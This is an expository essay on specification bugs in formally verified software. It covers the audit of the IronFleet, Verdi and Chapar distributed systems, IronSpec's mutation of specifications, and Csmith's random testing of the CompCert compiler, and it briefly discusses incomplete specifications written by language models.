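# Specification Bugs in Formally Verified Software and What They Predict for Specifications Written by Language Models

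## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it takes on trust

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written description requires. Testing compares the program's results on some inputs with what the tester expected, whereas a proof covers all inputs. These proofs have taken a lot of work. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Language models now write many such proofs and some of the descriptions.

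People looking for bugs in formally verified software have found them in distributed systems, a compiler and cryptographic libraries. Errors in the proofs were seldom the cause. A proof shows that a program meets its specification under certain assumptions, and either the specification or the assumptions can be wrong.

Verification starts with the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the intent behind a program, expressed in a formal language through the types of the inputs and outputs and conditions on them. A precondition limits the inputs that callers may supply, and a postcondition relates the output to the input. Someone then writes the program, and a tool has to confirm that it meets the postcondition on every input that satisfies the precondition. Automatic provers such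 as Dafny and Verus search for most of the proof themselves, with hints from the programmer. With interactive provers such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, a person or a model writes out the proof in small steps, and a proof checker checks each step.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Take a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers. The obvious thing to require is that the output be in order. In Dafny, which is a programming language with a prover built in, that requirement and a program that meets it look like this:

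```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires that for any two positions i and j in the output, with i before j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The body ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the postcondition holds trivially and Dafny accepts the code.

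What the specification lacks is any link between output and input. A second clause supplies it:

```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset is a collection that ignores order but keeps count, so the clause requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring as often in one as in the other. When the input is [3, 1, 2], the number 3 never occurs in the routine's output, so the clause is false and Dafny reports that it cannot prove the postcondition. The routine satisfies the clause only on the empty list, and a proof has to cover every input. A program has to sort its input to satisfy both the new clause and the old one. Returning [3, 1, 2] unchanged, for example, satisfies the new clause but not the old one.

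It is easy to repair the specification only partly. If the second clause required only that every number in the output come from the input, the empty list would pass again. If it required the input and output to contain the same numbers but ignored how often each occurred, a routine that turned [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would pass. Bursuc and colleagues found a real case in a benchmark specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates. The specification required a number to be in the output if and only if it was in the input and occurred exactly once in the output. A language model satisfied this with the empty list, which makes both sides of the "if and only if" false for every number.

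*SpecAgent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes specifications, includes a mechanical check for gaps of this kind. The prover tries to show, from the postcondition alone, that two calls with the same input must return equal results. With only the order clause, the attempt fails because [] and [1, 2, 3] are both acceptable outputs for [3, 1, 2]. With both clauses, it should succeed. A postcondition that wrongly required descending order would also pass, because a list of numbers has only one descending arrangement. The check would also fail some good specifications that leave the program a choice on purpose.

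### The trusted computing base

The sorting routine touches only its own list, but a server reads files, receives packets and runs on a processor. Nobody can prove much about a server without assumptions about how its surroundings behave. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) therefore counts both these assumptions and the properties the system must have as the specification. The assumptions form the environment model. One might be that the network can lose a message but never alter one.

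A thin layer of unverified code, called the shim, nearly always connects verified code to its surroundings. It calls the operating system, unpacks messages and writes to the disk. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, uses the term "verification boundary" for the interface between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them.

Some statements are also taken on trust. An axiom is a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof. Developers use axioms for facts that they cannot prove or have not yet proved, such as that a certain processor instruction multiplies correctly. If an axiom is false, the checker still accepts proofs that rely on it, but those proofs no longer guarantee anything. Kobeissi reports that in one cryptographic library, a wrong specification of multiplication made proofs that relied on axioms unsound. Developers can also leave a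 statement unproved by accident. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, remind readers that it is easy to admit lemmas, the intermediate steps of a proof, without proving them.

A list of clauses per function gets unwieldy for large systems, so developers often write the specification as a second, much simpler program. The specification of a replicated database might be a single table that handles one request at a time, while the implementation is a group of servers that exchange messages, crash and recover. A refinement proof shows that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. It does not show that the implementation can produce every behaviour the specification allows. If the specification allows the table to run a repeated request twice, the database can refine it whether or not it filters out repeats.

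The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean anything: the specification with its environment model, the shim, the verification tools, the compiler, the runtime system and the hardware. Lim and colleagues, writing about proofs of compiled programs, divide it into three broader parts: the theorem statement with the test code it refers to, the environment model, and the proof checker with the machine it runs on. Neither list includes the proof itself. A typical proof in the project they discuss is about 600,000 lines long, and essentially nobody has to read it as long as the trusted parts are right.

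seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the hardware, and the correct behaviour of any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that their prover checked this proof correctly, but they tell readers to worry about the other assumptions first because those are much more likely to cause problems. The list omits the compiler because, on some types of processor, an automatic tool verifies the compiled binary against the C code. A project can extend verification to more of the system in this way, but some assumptions about the physical world always remain.

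### Five places where a fault can lie

Imagine that the sorting routine sits inside a small service that reads a file of temperatures, sorts them and sends them to a client. The client receives a wrong list. The fault can lie in any of these places:

1. The high-level specification: its authors forgot the rearrangement clause, and the routine returns an empty list.
2. The environment model: it rules out a disk that returns damaged data without reporting an error, and the disk in use does exactly that.
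3. The shim or other unverified code, including libraries and the runtime system: the function that turns text into numbers drops minus signs, so −5 enters the verified sort as 5.
4. The verification tools, including the prover, the compiler and the build scripts: a script runs the prover on last week's copy of the routine and reports success for today's.
5. The verified code itself: the routine swaps the last two numbers of every list longer than a thousand, although the specification forbids it.

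Each fault counts against the part that should be repaired. This rule settles most cases, but it can be ambiguous when the choice is between the environment model and the shim. Suppose the verified code relies on a network that never duplicates messages, and the real network does duplicate them. The developers could add duplicates to the model and prove that the code handles them, or they could have the shim filter them out. It seems fairest to count the fault against the shim when the model describes what the shim was supposed to deliver, and against the model when it misdescribes something the project cannot change, such as the disk. A different dividing line would produce different totals from the same bugs.

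Fonseca and colleagues point out that verified code can violate a verified property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the tools have a second bug that hides the first.

Lim and colleagues construct such a pair. Their example is a small C library that reads a stream in pieces. When a caller asks for more bytes than remain, the library should reduce the request to the number of bytes left, but it reduces it to the stream's total length instead. The specification is a short driver program that opens the stream, reads once and closes it, together with the requirement that the driver never crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. On the first read, the number of bytes left equals the total length, so the proof succeeds. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. The library needs to be fixed, and the specification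 needs to cover repeated reads.

Verified code can also fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. In one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues audited, a function generated from verified code used up its stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls, and crashed the server. The proofs did not cover stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues classified this as a fault in the shim layer's runtime. By the rule of repair, it fits better under verified code, since that function would have to change. It also corresponds to a gap in the environment model, which leaves out stack memory.

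### Wrong, incomplete and missing specifications

Specification bugs include both wrong and incomplete specifications. A specification is wrong if a program must misbehave to meet it. For example, if a sorting specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input but its order clause has ≥ instead of ≤, only a routine that sorts backwards can meet it. A specification is incomplete if a program can meet it and still misbehave. The order clause alone is incomplete because a routine that always returns an empty list meets it.

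*Beyond Postconditions* (2025), which examines whether language models can infer specifications, defines the distinction precisely. A specification is sound if every violation of it is a real bug in the program, and complete if every buggy program violates it. The backwards order clause is unsound because a correct sorting routine violates it. The original order clause is sound because any out-of-order output is a bug, but it is incomplete because the program that returns nothing never violates it.

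An overly strict precondition weakens the guarantee. For example, a sorting routine that only has to work on lists that are already sorted can pass verification by leaving them unchanged.

Both kinds of bug turn up in specifications written by models. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models turn problem statements into formal specifications, includes a problem whose solution must be the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. One model's postcondition required a valid rectangle but not one with the smallest ratio. On a different problem, a model wrote a condition so convoluted that it rejected correct solutions.

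Some code has no specification, rather than a wrong or incomplete one. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes an instance in lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. The proofs cover compression and decompression, but the module that reads ZIP file headers and extracts their contents has no theorems. It takes a size from an untrusted header and passes it to memory allocation without a check. Closer review of the existing theorems would not have exposed this. Someone would have had to write theorems about the module or test it like any other code.

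An incomplete specification can go unnoticed for years, whereas faults in unverified code often show up when the code runs, as a server crash or a wrong answer. Suppose the developers of the sorting routine had written a correct merge sort but proved only the order clause. Users would get sorted lists, every test would pass and the prover would report no errors. If someone later rewrote the routine for speed and the new version lost a few numbers from the end of long lists, the prover would still report no errors. Fonseca and colleagues showed the same thing on a real system, where they changed seven lines to disable a safeguard and the program "still verified".

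Wrong specifications tend to be easier to notice, because the proof of a correct program fails and someone has to find out why. A missing precondition can have the same effect. In another *Verus-SpecGym* case, two models left out a guarantee about the input that any proof of correctness would have needed, so an attempt to verify a correct program would have failed. Leaving out part of a postcondition makes the proof easier, because the developer has less to prove, and the prover's report looks the same as it would for a complete specification.

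## An audit of three verified distributed systems

In 2015 and 2016, three research groups published IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which are distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and it has to give right answers even when some computers crash or the network loses messages. Fonseca and colleagues audited all three and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, eleven in shims and three in verification tools. (One section of their paper gives the number of tool bugs as four, but both the descriptions there and the paper's table include only three.) They found no bugs in the protocols, the procedures that keep the computers' copies of the data consistent, although they looked hard for them.

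### What each system promised

IronFleet and Verdi protect a program against crashes by running copies of it, called replicas, on several servers. The program has to be a state machine, meaning that its current state and the next request fully determine its reply and its new state. Counters and simple databases are examples. If all replicas start in the same state and handle the same requests in the same order, they stay identical, and the service keeps running when a few of them crash. One replica, the leader, proposes the order, and a protocol makes sure that the others agree to it. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft.

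Both groups set out to prove linearizability. A service is linearizable if every operation appears to take effect at a single moment between the client's request and the response. If one client sets a value to 5 and gets a confirmation, any client that reads the value afterward must get 5 or something newer. To clients, the replicas look like one machine that handles one request at a time.

In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues described the specification of their replication library as "simply linearizability", meaning that the library must produce the same outputs as the application would if it ran on a single machine. They considered the specification's 85 lines easy to inspect. Their environment model lets the network delay, drop or duplicate packets but not alter them. They also proved a liveness property, meaning that something useful eventually happens. Specifically,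 a client that keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply, as long as enough replicas keep running without exhausting their memory and the network eventually delivers messages on time.

Verdi's developers aimed to prove linearizability but not liveness. They wrote and verified the system in Coq, translated it automatically into OCaml, and added some OCaml code by hand. Of the three systems, only Verdi saved its data to disk so that a server could recover after a crash, but its developers did not verify the recovery code.

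Chapar, also built with Coq and OCaml, is a key-value store, a database that keeps each value under a name. Its developers proved that it provides causal consistency, which is weaker than linearizability. Causal consistency requires that a client who sees an event's effect can also see the event. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts that she has done so, anyone who sees the post must be able to see the photo. The developers also checked some client programs with a model checker, which explores a program's possible executions.

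### How the audit worked

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs. They read the source code, specifications and documentation, noted the assumptions, and guessed how each might fail. They tested these guesses with debuggers, hand-written test cases and a fuzzer that disturbed the network and the file system while the servers ran. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two and for bugs that other researchers had found in unverified systems.

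The developers confirmed every problem, so false alarms are unlikely, though IronFleet's developers denied that one of the problems was a bug. Verdi's developers had already fixed two on their own. Nobody knows how many bugs the audit missed. It concentrated on server code and specifications, and excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers. All three systems were research prototypes.

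### A request that runs twice

Suppose a client asks a replicated counter to add one and gets no reply. The request or the reply may have been lost, or the server may have crashed. The client cannot tell which, so it sends the request again, and the servers may receive it twice. The network can also duplicate packets. Replication libraries usually handle this by having each client number its requests, so that a server can skip any request it has already run. This gives exactly-once execution, which means that a request takes effect once however many copies arrive.

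IronFleet's code detected duplicate requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues labelled this bug I1. They disabled the detection by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. With the changed library, a client that asks once for a counter to go up by one may find that it has gone up by two.

They also showed the gap without using the implementation. IronFleet comes with a small counter application that has its own specification. They combined that specification with the library's and proved in Dafny that after a single counter operation, the counter can be in any state. Exactly-once execution would allow only one state.

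IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification does not guarantee exactly-once execution, but said they had known about the omission. They said that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include this guarantee, and that the application could filter out duplicates itself. In response, they added a comment to the source code. Fonseca and colleagues still counted I1 as a bug because applications generally expect exactly-once execution from a replication library and can give wrong results without it. In a talk about the audit, they also cited another 2015 paper to support their reading of linearizability.

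The disagreement seems to be about what counts as one operation. If an operation is what the client asked for, a client that asks for one increment and reads 2 has seen a result that no single counter would give, so the service is not linearizable. If every request that reaches the servers is an operation, two copies of a request are two operations. A single machine that did not filter out duplicates would also run both, so the result fits the developers' description of their specification. Both readings are defensible, but someone choosing a library because it is "linearizable" probably expects the first. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the omission was not obvious to them at first, even though they were reading the specification to find faults. This is a reason not to rely on inspection, even for a specification of 85 lines.

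Hawblitzel and colleagues did prove exactly-once delivery in IronFleet's other system, a key-value store called IronKV that moves data between servers. IronKV's specification was a plain table of keys and values, and the proof that the servers behave like that table relied on each transfer arriving exactly once. The replication library's specification did not require a proof of exactly-once delivery.

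Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that might have found I1. It does negative testing, which means breaking the program on purpose and checking whether verification then fails. The developer chooses which functions to target and limits the number of changes. The tool then picks places in the Dafny code at random and changes part of a condition, blocks an update to a data structure or comments out a statement. If the altered program still verifies, the original had some behaviour that the specification did not require.

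They ran the tool on three IronFleet functions and counted how many attempts it needed, on average, to disable duplicate detection in a way that still verified:

| Function | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| `LProposerProcessRequest` | 18 |
| `HandleRequestBatchImpl` | 377 |
| `ProposerProcessRequest` | 8,015 |

The search can take a lot of computation because IronFleet describes its behaviour at two levels below the specification, an abstract protocol and the executable code, and the code must refine the protocol. Disabling a feature in only one of them breaks the proof, so the tool has to find matching changes in both. Fonseca and colleagues also knew which functions to target. A developer who didn't suspect a problem with duplicates would have to try many more. Proving a lemma like the one about the counter takes far less computation, but somebody has to think of the lemma first. Fonseca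 and colleagues suggest that people who did not write the specification should write such tests.

### An assertion that cannot fail

The other specification bug, C4, is in one of Chapar's example client programs, which follows the story of Alice's photo. Bob's side of the program should check that whenever he sees the post, he can also see the photo. In simplified form, it does this:

```
post = get(Post)
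if post == "Uploaded":
    photo = get(Photo)
    assert post != ""
```

The last line should test `photo`. As written, it tests `post`, and the program reaches that line only if `post` equals "Uploaded", so the assertion always holds. The model checker could explore every execution, including those in which the photo is missing, without reporting a violation. No other assertion in the program checked for the photo. The developers agreed to apply a patch that changed `post` to `photo`.

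C4 matters less than I1 because it weakens the check on one example but does not affect the proof about the servers. Still, it is easy to make and hard to notice when the run passes. Measuring line coverage would not have helped, because every line can run. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), a later audit of other verified software, found that coverage reports did not reliably expose specification bugs. It also used vacuity detection, which looks for postconditions that no execution can reach.

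Neither I1 nor C4 made a server crash or return a wrong result.

### Eleven bugs in the shims

The shim bugs affected running servers. Verdi had eight, Chapar had three, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none. For each bug, the developers had relied on something that the shim or its environment did not provide.

| Bug | What the developers relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
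| V1 | One read from a connection returns a whole request | A partial request crashed the server |
| V2 | Arguments contain no separators | A client could slip in extra commands, and later requests got wrong answers |
| V3 | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | The server crashed each time it tried to recover |
| V4 | No crash interrupts the replacement of a snapshot | The server lost data |
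| V5 | A snapshot that fails to open does not exist | The server silently ignored earlier operations |
| V6 | Incoming packets fit into the buffer | The server crashed |
| V7 | Packets can be any size | The leader stopped answering clients |
| V8 | Stack memory does not run out | The leader crashed |
| C1 | The network never duplicates packets | Old updates overwrote newer ones |
| C2 | The network never loses packets | Clients never saw an update, and sometimes missed later ones too |
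| C3 | A failed send leaves nothing behind | Servers hung or stored corrupted data |

V1 is a common mistake in network programming. Verdi's clients sent their requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes with no marks between messages. When a server reads from the stream, it gets whatever has arrived so far, which may be only part of a request. Verdi's server tried to parse the partial request and crashed. The fix is to buffer the input until the request is complete.

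Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which may lose, duplicate or reorder packets. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which this violates causal consistency (C1). Client A sets a key to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B reads "Request" and, in response, sets a second key to "Reply". The network then delivers a duplicate of the packet containing A's first update. Before a server applies an update, it checks that it has applied the updates on which the new one depends. The old update passes this check, so the server applies it again and the first key goes back to "NA". Client C now reads "NA" from the first key and "Reply" from the second, so it sees the reply without the request that prompted it.

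Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in their model. This is true, and the proof was sound, but the algorithm came from earlier work that assumed a reliable network, and the shim did not provide one. The developers' suggested remedies included adding acknowledgements, which would repair the shim, and modelling reordered messages, which would change the specification. The model described what the shim was supposed to deliver, so C1 is a bug in the shim, as Fonseca and colleagues classified it.

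C3 involved a function in OCaml's standard library that Chapar used to turn messages into bytes and send them. If a message was too long for a UDP packet, the send failed, but the beginning of the message stayed in an internal buffer and went out with later messages. The library's documentation did not mention this behavior. Fonseca and colleagues built a test in which the leftover bytes and a later request combined into a valid packet containing arguments that no client had supplied. OCaml's developers confirmed the problem, which could affect other verified systems that use the library.

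Verdi's disk bugs came from treating disk operations as atomic, meaning they happen completely or not at all. The server recorded operations in a log. If it crashed during a write, the log ended with a partial entry, and the recovery code crashed on reading it (V3). An administrator who understood the problem could delete the partial entry by hand without losing anything. After every 1,000 events, the server also saved a snapshot of its whole state and emptied the log, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash in between destroyed the data (V4).

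Three more Verdi bugs appeared when a replica had been offline and the leader had to send it everything it had missed. At about 200 missed requests, the packet was too large for the receiver's buffer (V6). At about 2,500, it was too large to send, and the leader stopped answering its clients (V7). With both bugs fixed, the auditors let the replica fall more than 500,000 requests behind and found V8, the stack overflow in a function generated from verified code. The function collects the missing log entries by calling itself once for each entry. After the leader crashed, another server could take over, try to update the same replica and crash too, until the whole system was down.

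Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend proving liveness, which neither Verdi's nor Chapar's developers had tried to do. A liveness proof would still depend on its assumptions. IronFleet's liveness proof assumes that replicas never run out of memory, and a proof for Verdi with the same assumption would not have ruled out V8. Proving limits on resource use helps more directly. IronFleet's developers proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, but to do so they had to limit the size of the application's state.

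### A build tool that mistook a crash for success

All three tool bugs were in the software used to verify IronFleet. Dafny passes its work to a lower-level verifier called Boogie, which calls a prover called Z3. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, runs Dafny on each file, checks Dafny's printed output for errors, and compiles the file if it finds none.

IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of Z3 but 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed on startup (I4). Dafny then printed a summary showing no errors, because the summary counted only errors that Z3 had found, followed by a notice that Z3 had crashed. NuBuild stopped reading at the summary (I2), so it reported success for every program and compiled it, even if the program asserted something false.

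A developer would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because no warning appeared, the build produced a new binary whenever the source changed, and it took roughly as long as usual. Supplying the right libraries would have removed only this trigger. NuBuild can also spread its work over many remote machines, and if one ran out of memory and killed the prover, the files the prover was checking would pass while the rest of the build worked normally. The developers accepted a patch that made NuBuild look for the crash notice first.

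I3 was similar. If a user interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS, Dafny reported that it had verified the files, although this time it compiled nothing. This happened because Boogie handled only one type of error from the prover, and an interruption produced a different type.

Fonseca and colleagues stress that neither I2 nor I3 was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. However, they had excluded that part from their search, so this is only weak evidence that it is sound. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes on the study raise the same reservation about Z3, which is complex, and Coq, whose developers keep a list of critical bugs.

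### The test kit

Fonseca and colleagues used what they had learned to build a test kit called PK, which tests the code around the verified parts. Besides the negative testing tool, it contains three small programs that connect directly to Verdi's shim, with the verified code removed. One checks that messages between servers arrive intact, another does the same for messages between clients and servers, and the third checks that the log survives recovery. Timeouts catch servers that hang. The fuzzer intercepts calls to the operating system and imitates things the system is allowed to do but rarely does, such as duplicating a packet, writing half a block to disk or returning a temporary error.

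PK tests the verification tools on programs that should fail verification. If the tools accept one, something is wrong with the tools. The authors recommend running these checks in the real build environment, at least whenever developers build binaries for use. The checks would then immediately reveal a prover crash like the one in I2.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing C4, I3 and V8. This is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs it would find in another system, because the kit was designed around the bugs already found. But it shows that ordinary testing could detect most of the 16 once someone had decided to test the assumptions.

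By April 2017, developers had fixed six of the 16 bugs: C4, the three tool bugs, V6 and V7. The V7 fix was partial. It improved error handling but still did not let a server send a very large update.

### What the missing protocol bugs are worth

To judge how much the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems meant, the auditors collected confirmed bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for four widely known unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They excluded minor bugs and ones that did not affect correct functioning. Of the remaining 555 bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

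"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" warns against comparing the totals. The unverified systems had far more features, large teams and many users who reported problems, whereas the verified ones were prototypes that a few researchers had searched by hand. Finding 16 bugs in the verified systems against 555 in the unverified ones therefore cannot show that verification made the software more reliable.

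The comparison of protocol bugs is fairer but still rests on small numbers. LogCabin is the unverified system closest in size to the verified ones, with 27,000 lines of code against 20,000 to 54,000, and only one of its 23 bugs was in the protocol. The auditors found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes. Because they searched long and deliberately, this is stronger evidence than if they had waited for bug reports. They explain the result by arguing that a bug in verified code can go unnoticed only if a second bug hides it.

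Protocol bugs still occur in deployed systems. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports serious ones in the consensus protocol of one such system. The system's engineers wrote formal specifications, compared them with recorded runs of the program and also used ordinary testing, but they did not attempt a full proof of the code. They fixed the bugs before any customer was affected.

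Only about 2 percent of the 555 bugs were in protocols, while 230 were in the storage of data on individual machines and 160 were in management tools. Verifying only the protocol would therefore leave most of a mature system's reported bugs in place, though a protocol bug may do more damage than a typical bug in a management tool. None of the three verified systems used several threads on one machine, and Fonseca and colleagues attribute 24 of the 555 bugs to that kind of concurrency.

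### Later searches for specification bugs

In the closest follow-up, *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, one of whom had worked on IronFleet, reversed negative testing by altering specifications instead of programs. Their tool makes a small change to a specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, and discards the result if it is no stricter than the original. It then runs the existing proof against the stricter version. If the proof still passes, the program does more than the original specification required, and a person has to decide whether the gap was intentional. Specifications are smaller than programs, and a tool can often compare the strictness of two logical formulas automatically, which it cannot do for two arbitrary pieces of code.

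They combined this with simpler automatic checks and short proofs about particular cases, similar to the lemma about IronFleet's counter. They found ten specification bugs across six verified projects, and the developers confirmed all ten. Four were in distributed protocols that the Ethereum blockchain community uses.

Three of these concerned QBFT, a protocol that must work even when some of the participating computers are hostile. Its environment model describes what a hostile computer can do, and should allow everything short of breaking the cryptography. Honest computers approve a block of transactions by attaching a signature called a commit seal, and a block becomes final when it has enough seals. The model let a hostile computer copy seals from some types of message but not others. Real attackers would not have this limit, so the proof covered fewer attacks than it should have.

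When Goldweber and colleagues removed the limit, the safety proof failed, and they constructed an example that violated the safety property. The violation depended on another mistake in the model, which in effect let a hostile computer forge signatures by sending proposals with honest computers' seals that it had never received. The third bug was in a function for creating new blocks, which had a specification but no code. The specification was so loose that even an honest computer could propose a block that already carried a full set of seals. The proof had passed with these mistakes in place because they hid one another. The model let attackers use forged signatures but prevented them from using some that they could actually obtain.

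The fourth bug was in a protocol that lets a group of computers jointly do the work of one Ethereum validator, a participant that vouches for new blocks. The environment model was too vague about which statements a hostile member could produce. The tool made 110 changes to this part of the model and checked them in about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers. Seven changes survived every check, and three of those led to the bug's discovery. Across all the specifications they tested, Goldweber and colleagues found 61 surviving changes and judged 13 to be false alarms.

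In both protocols, all the surviving changes were in the environment model and none were in the safety property. The safety properties may still be incomplete, because the tool only alters existing conditions, and a specification can also omit a condition entirely, as happened with I1.

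## Random testing and review of the CompCert compiler

Most verified software relies on a compiler to translate its source code correctly into processor instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. Xavier Leroy started the project, and its developers wrote most of the compiler in Coq and first released it in 2008. According to the project's website, AbsInt, which sells the compiler, got it qualified in March 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. Developers of critical flight software could then claim certification credit from the use of a compiler for the first time.

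Compilers are much easier to test heavily than distributed systems, because a tool can generate millions of test programs and compare the results across compilers. The evidence on CompCert therefore includes years of random testing as well as expert review.

### What the theorem covers

Under CompCert's theorem, if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code (a readable form of the processor's instructions) has the same observable behaviour as the source program. Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for errors, such as reading past the end of an array, after which a program may do anything. Observable behaviour includes the program's calls to the system library.

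Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, write the conclusion as

Behav(s) ⊇ Behav(t)

where s is the source program, t is the assembly program that CompCert makes from it, and Behav is the set of behaviours a program can show. The two sets need not be equal, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function. The theorem is thus a refinement proof in which the C program serves as the specification of the assembly program. CompCert translates in a series of passes, 19 of them in version 2.4. Its developers proved the result pass by pass, and the proofs chain together because a subset of a subset is a subset.

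A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this theorem, much as the empty list satisfied the sorting routine's order clause. The theorem therefore does not cover crashes of the compiler itself.

To state the theorem, the developers also had to write a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what programs do, for both C and assembly. Donaldson (2026), a personal account of work on verification and testing, divides what was then 42,000 lines of Coq into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the semantics of its various languages and 32,000 for the proof. Someone who relies on the theorem has to trust the part of those 4,000 lines that describes C and assembly, but can rely on Coq to check the rest. The assembly semantics is an environment model, because it describes the processor.

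In 2011, CompCert's proof covered only the middle stages of compilation from C source to binary. Unverified code parsed the source and worked out the type of each expression, including C's implicit conversions between number types. The verified passes then produced a list of instructions as a data structure. Unverified code expanded some of these instructions into several and printed them all as text, which an external assembler and linker turned into a program. The developers added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015.

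### How Csmith writes its tests

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require knowing the correct output in advance. If one compiler's output differs from the majority's, that compiler probably has a bug. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

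The comparison is fair only if every test program has a single meaning. When a program has undefined behaviour, two correct compilers can produce different results from it. The C99 standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith has to avoid all of them or keep them from affecting the output.

Csmith does some of its safety checks while it generates a program. It picks each statement and expression at random from a grammar, analyses the new fragment, and discards it if it might be unsafe. The analysis tracks, for example, where every pointer may point. Loops are harder to check because a later line can make an earlier one unsafe on the next iteration. If a loop writes through a pointer on its first line and sets the pointer to null on its last, the write is safe on the first iteration but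 not on the second. When Csmith finishes generating a loop, it rechecks the whole loop and deletes lines from the end until the loop is safe.

Other hazards are easier to handle at run time. Csmith replaces arithmetic that might overflow with calls to functions that check the operands first, and it forces array indices into range. At the end, the test program prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables, and the testers compare these numbers.

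The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so it could not test how compilers handle them. Donaldson recounts that researchers used Csmith to find fifty bugs in Frama-C, a program analyser, and that Frama-C in turn exposed undefined behaviour in some Csmith programs, which were supposed to have none.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two big open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler the group tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

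### What Csmith found in CompCert

The first wrong-code bug in CompCert involved this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a logical "and", so its result is a signed integer, either 0 or 1, even though `x` is unsigned. Since −1 is less than both values, the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give that result, because −1 converted to an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295.

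This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end. The verified passes correctly translated a program that already had the wrong meaning. All six bugs were outside the proofs, like those in Verdi's shim and in lean-zip. Partly in response, Leroy extended the verified part of CompCert to include C's implicit conversions.

Two further bugs led CompCert to generate instructions like this one:

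```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

The instruction reserves a large block of stack memory by moving an address down by 44,432 bytes, but PowerPC stores the offset in a 16-bit field, which can only hold −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's PowerPC semantics placed no limit on the offset, so they described an instruction that the real processor does not have. The proof was correct for the processor they described. This is a bug in the environment model, because the model is wrong about the processor, which the project cannot change.

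The developers had left the limit out because they assumed the assembler would reject any offset that was too large. It did, so users got an error message instead of a wrong program. The unverified assembler caught a mistake that the proof could not, but only because the offset did not fit in the instruction. If a model gets the meaning of a legal instruction wrong, the assembler will not report an error.

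The same mistake recurred. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017) lists an overflow in ARM addresses when stack frames are large. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) found another on 64-bit ARM and one in CakeML, a different verified compiler. They conclude that developers easily forget limits on the size of numbers inside instructions.

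Apart from these bugs and a handful of crashes, Yang and colleagues found no faults in CompCert. Csmith exposed no bugs in its middle end, where most optimisation takes place, though it had exposed some there in all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing.

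This result is better evidence for verification than the absence of protocol bugs in the audit by Fonseca and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of tests on all the compilers and had designed Csmith to exercise the middle end. The result still covers only the parts of C that Csmith generates.

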